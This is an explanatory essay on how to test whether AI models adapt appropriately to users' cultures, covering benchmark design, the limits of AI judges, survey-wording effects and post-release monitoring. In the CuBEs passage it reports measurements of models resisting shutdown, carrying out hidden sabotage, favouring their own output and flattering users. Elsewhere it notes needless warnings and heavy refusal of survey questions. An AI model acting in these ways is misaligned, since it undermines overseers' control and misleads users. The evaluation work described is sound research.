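A tester can find out whether a user's background affects a response by changing only the background. The same request about the meeting might come from Manila, Oslo or an unnamed place. A model's answers also vary by chance, so the tester should run each version several times. If the advice changes in 12% of comparisons between cities but in 9% of comparisons between identical prompts, the city probably accounts for only about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

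Testers should state the user's background directly in some prompts ("I work in Manila"), hint at it in others, such as with a price in pesos, and leave it out of the rest, where any adaptation is based on a guess. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a similar design, in which each of 150 invented users has 15 attributes but reveals only three facts. Judges then check the model's claims about the rest.

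The requests should include some for which the user's background is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues took such requests from standard tests of common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows how one could write others based on the coworker case.

| Kind of case | Request | What should happen when only the background changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fact | "Is the March total 412 or 512?" | The answer stays the same |
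| Local fact | "Could I be fined for saying this?" | The answer follows local law |
| Manner | "Write the message to my coworker." | The tone may change, but the correct figure stays |
| Norm of conduct | "Should I correct him in the meeting?" | The response takes account of how colleagues there may react |
| Harm to others | "Can it wait until the client has signed?" | The warning stays |

Borah and colleagues' PACT scenarios could supply further cases in which a norm conflicts with a user's own wish.

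The test should include some populations that supplied no ratings, surveys or written norms for the model's training after pretraining. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the model learned about the populations being tested. A tester can't exclude a whole country from pretraining, because people almost everywhere have written something on the web, but can still find out how the model treats people who were not represented among its annotators.

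People from each population should judge the responses, and they need to know who the user is. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who could not see the user's profile preferred the response written without using that profile in 62.5% of comparisons, but only 54.8% when the evaluator could see it. Most of that change disappeared when the researchers substituted a scrambled profile, so the evaluator was responding mainly to the match between response and user.

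Judges' scores are also hard to compare between countries. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores. A 6 from a Japanese judge might therefore reflect the same satisfaction as an 8 from an American. Having each judge choose between two responses avoids part of this problem.

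The tester should keep the judges' disagreement in the score. If seven out of ten judges want the assistant to adapt, adapting can count as 0.3 of an error and holding its position as 0.7. The tester should check factual cases against evidence, because a vote can't settle whether the March total is 412. Judges like the user may overlook her coworker or the client, so the tester should include people in the position of those affected when judging harm.

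A model also needs the option to ask. With the earlier penalty of 0.2 per question, a model that asked about 80 of the 200 requests and made 20 errors on the rest would have a total of 36, better than B's 50. A model that asked every time would also beat B, with a total of 40, but users would soon tire of it. The tester should therefore set a higher penalty for questions that the user has already answered or whose answers could not change the response.

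Finally, the test should continue over several conversations. If the woman says in the first that she prefers frankness, the assistant should remember this when it next helps her write to a colleague, but it shouldn't make a condolence letter blunt. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tests how six open models pick up unstated norms in five simulated cultures. The models adapted better when they had a memory, and better still when they updated it after each session instead of each turn. Smaller models sometimes inferred a norm correctly but did not follow it.

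### CuBEs and the limits of AI judges

Local judges are expensive, so many developers use AI models instead. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested whether these models share local people's views of acceptable behaviour. The study covered 12 countries, including the United States, Germany, Egypt, India and Uganda, and six kinds of bad behaviour: resisting shutdown, encouraging delusions, carrying out hidden sabotage on instruction, political bias, favouring the model's own output, and implicit stereotyping. Few of these involve deference directly, but each requires a judgement about where acceptable behaviour ends.

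The researchers wrote 11 questions about those boundaries, such as whether helping with a practical task endorses the belief behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned them into 372 short scenes, 31 set in each country. In a scene from the Philippines, a user believes in *usog*, the folk idea that a stranger's attention can make someone ill. The AI rejects this as a medical explanation but helps the user record both the symptoms and the stranger's visit for a doctor.

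Five annotators from each of 12 countries rated its 31 scenes, which produced 1,860 labels. They answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether the AI had shown the bad behaviour. The majorities in all the countries agreed on only one of the 11 questions. For example, annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria judged stereotyping more strictly than those elsewhere.

Some of this variation may not be cultural. Each country had its own scenes, so a stricter verdict in Pakistan could mean that the Pakistani scene was more blatant. Five people are also too few to establish a national view. If 60% of a population would answer yes and 40% no, the majority of a random group of five would say no 32% of the time. Annotators from the same country often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

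Ayad and colleagues then gave the scenes to four AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash matched the local majorities best, each with an agreement of about 0.63. But the AI judges tended towards one "modal" view, and their verdicts varied less between countries than local people's did. A judge that applies one standard everywhere can still have high overall agreement, because it will be right wherever countries agree. Its errors will concern the populations that differ from the rest, which are the ones a test of deference most needs to represent.

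In the main experiment, AI models played users in conversations with 13 other models, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the bad behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias when the scenes named no country, but 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenes without a country drew on American disputes between conservatives and progressives, while non-Western scenes raised issues such as religion and colonial history. The sabotage score for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 4.67 without a named country to 8.31 across the 12. A developer that tested without naming a country would have overestimated Claude's political bias in those countries and underestimated Kimi's sabotage.

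These gaps need careful interpretation too. Most single-country averages come from nine conversations, and only 14 of the 78 differences between the no-country score and the 12-country average were clearly distinguishable from zero. A low score for political bias in Egypt could also mean that Gemini failed to detect the bias there.

*JuICE* (2026) examines the mistakes AI judges overlook. Forty-four native speakers helped mark errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. No AI judge found more than 48% of the errors people found. One story set in Indonesia used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although an Indonesian reader would associate it with funerals. Errors of association, context or tone made up 46.5% of those people found, but only 24.0% of those a GPT model found. AI judges did better when given a list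 of error types and examples. A developer could use AI judges for a first pass, as long as local people also check a sample of the responses the judges approve.

### Noticing a custom that nobody mentions

People rarely ask whether a plan breaks a local custom they don't know about. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models flag such conflicts without being asked. They worked with native speakers to choose 20 sensitive customs or laws for each of ten countries, and hid each one in five ordinary requests. In Türkiye, for example, a user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw bread away, which many people there consider disrespectful. A response passes if it points out the problem.

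When asked about the customs more directly, the ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.9% in the longer requests. The table shows the percentages for some of the models and countries.

| Model | United States | South Korea | India | Türkiye | All ten countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 89 | 63 | 64 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87 | 88 | 58 | 54 | 72.7 |
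| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 75 | 63 | 52 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 84 | 73 | 41 | 44 | 60.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Average of ten models | 69.5 | 59.8 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most scored below 15%. Training a model on a country's language was evidently not enough for it to recognize that country's customs.

Pointing out a custom leaves the choice to the user, so the benchmark measures something useful without rewarding blind obedience to local norms. But every request contains a problem, so a model that attached a cultural warning to everything would score 100%. The same flaw favours Model A in the worked example. Adding an equal number of requests without a problem would reveal needless warnings.

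### When wording changes the answer

Survey questions are the most common way to compare a model's values with a population's. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed how easily the format of the questions affects the result. They gave five models 180 international survey questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

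The options a test offers can create an apparent bias. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models and calculated a ratio for each model and question:

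noise-to-signal = (variation between reruns + variation between wordings) / variation between models.

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 between reruns and 1.0 between wordings, while different models' answers differ by 1.2. The noise totals 1.5, which is 1.25 times the difference the survey is supposed to detect. Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate this ratio in 117 cases, and it exceeded 1 in 49 of them. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. Two models refused so many questions that the researchers could not place them on the map.

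The ratio somewhat overstates inconsistency, because it also rises when models agree with one another, even if each is consistent. The broad finding about Western values also held up, since all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. Surveys can therefore show roughly where models stand, but not whether one is closer to Germany than to the Netherlands.

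Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, reply that a test can still rank models reliably. They gave 20 models 224 short dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the model's role, the topic, the language or the randomness setting changed, but the order of the models stayed broadly similar. However, each dilemma's options always appeared in the same order. A text check could identify the answer that raised the score in 141 items, and that answer came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high in every condition. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test with the order reversed. They also have no human answers for comparison, so their ranking can't show which population a model resembles.

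Asking a model for decisions instead of self-descriptions can make its answers less sensitive to wording. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording changed models' answers to a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, but their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. The order of the options can still affect decisions. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models tested, although paraphrasing usually changed nothing. A tester can present every question in both orders, or drop the options and judge a written response. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and invite others to try to overturn the results.

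A close match with survey data can also mislead. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models describe every country as close to the global average. A model could therefore appear well aligned with a country near that average even if its answers reflect nothing specific to that country. Eriksson and colleagues' correlations avoid this problem because a model scores well only if it gets the differences between societies right.

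### Country, language and trivia

Tests commonly use a country or a language to represent a culture, though Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the three as interchangeable. XL-SafetyBench pairs each country with one language, so nobody can tell whether models did badly on India because of Indian customs or because the requests were in Hindi. CuBEs, by contrast, sets all its scenes in English, so it can't test how models behave in other languages.

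A tester can vary language and country separately, for example with an Egyptian who writes in Arabic, an Egyptian who writes in English and a Moroccan who writes in Arabic. Choi and colleagues plan to compare Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which share Spanish. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses only English and changes the country. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. Poor command of a local language cannot explain that difference, though the rules for Nigeria may have been easier to follow. These designs do not capture differences within a country, so a tester also needs judges of different classes, religions, ages and occupations.

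Oh and colleagues object that many tests reduce culture to trivia, such as questions about festivals and food. They argue that tests of supposedly neutral skills, such as writing emails, also depend on culture. In their example, Korean emails to a superior often open with a remark about the season or the weather. A model could answer every question about Korean holidays and still write an email that seems abrupt. Mwesigwa similarly proposes that researchers start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", to find the situations in which it matters.

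Trivia tests have some value because they are easy to run and check, and an assistant that has never heard of a custom cannot take it into account. But the drop from 83.2% to 49.9% in XL-SafetyBench shows how much these tests can overstate what a model does in practice. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests use conversations, consider style and allow more than one correct answer. Oh and colleagues propose that communities help design the tasks, because outsiders don't know what they have left out. For instance, people who work in English as a second language may care a great deal about help polishing their English, which standard tests often ignore.

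### Watching for mistakes after release

Even a well-designed test covers only the situations its designers thought of. After release, users bring others, and some of their reactions show that the assistant misjudged how far to defer. A user may write "I didn't ask what people here would do", delete the name of her city and ask again, or switch to English to get a straighter answer. A developer can compare how often such reactions occur across languages, countries and versions of the assistant. Companies can update a model without announcing it, as Nguyen and Ahmad point out, so outside testers should repeat their benchmarks periodically.

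A random sample of conversations would reveal little about small populations. Oh and colleagues note that data on how people use these models come overwhelmingly from the United States and other Western countries. Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's conversations come from one country, and the assistant misjudges local norms in 2% of those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 50 from that country, with about one mistake among them. A sample of 5,000 conversations from that country alone would include about 100 such mistakes. Anthropic's study of Claude's values similarly sampled each language about equally.

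Users will mostly complain when the assistant defers too little or stereotypes them clumsily. They seldom complain about flattery, and the woman with the resignation letter can't complain about an option she never saw. To find these cases, local reviewers need to read conversations that users were happy with, with the users' consent and their names removed. A developer could also ask willing users a few weeks later what they did and whether they regret it. If the woman with the Monday meeting replies that she kept quiet on the assistant's advice and the client signed, the developer can add her case to the benchmark, along with a matched version in which no contract depends on the figures.
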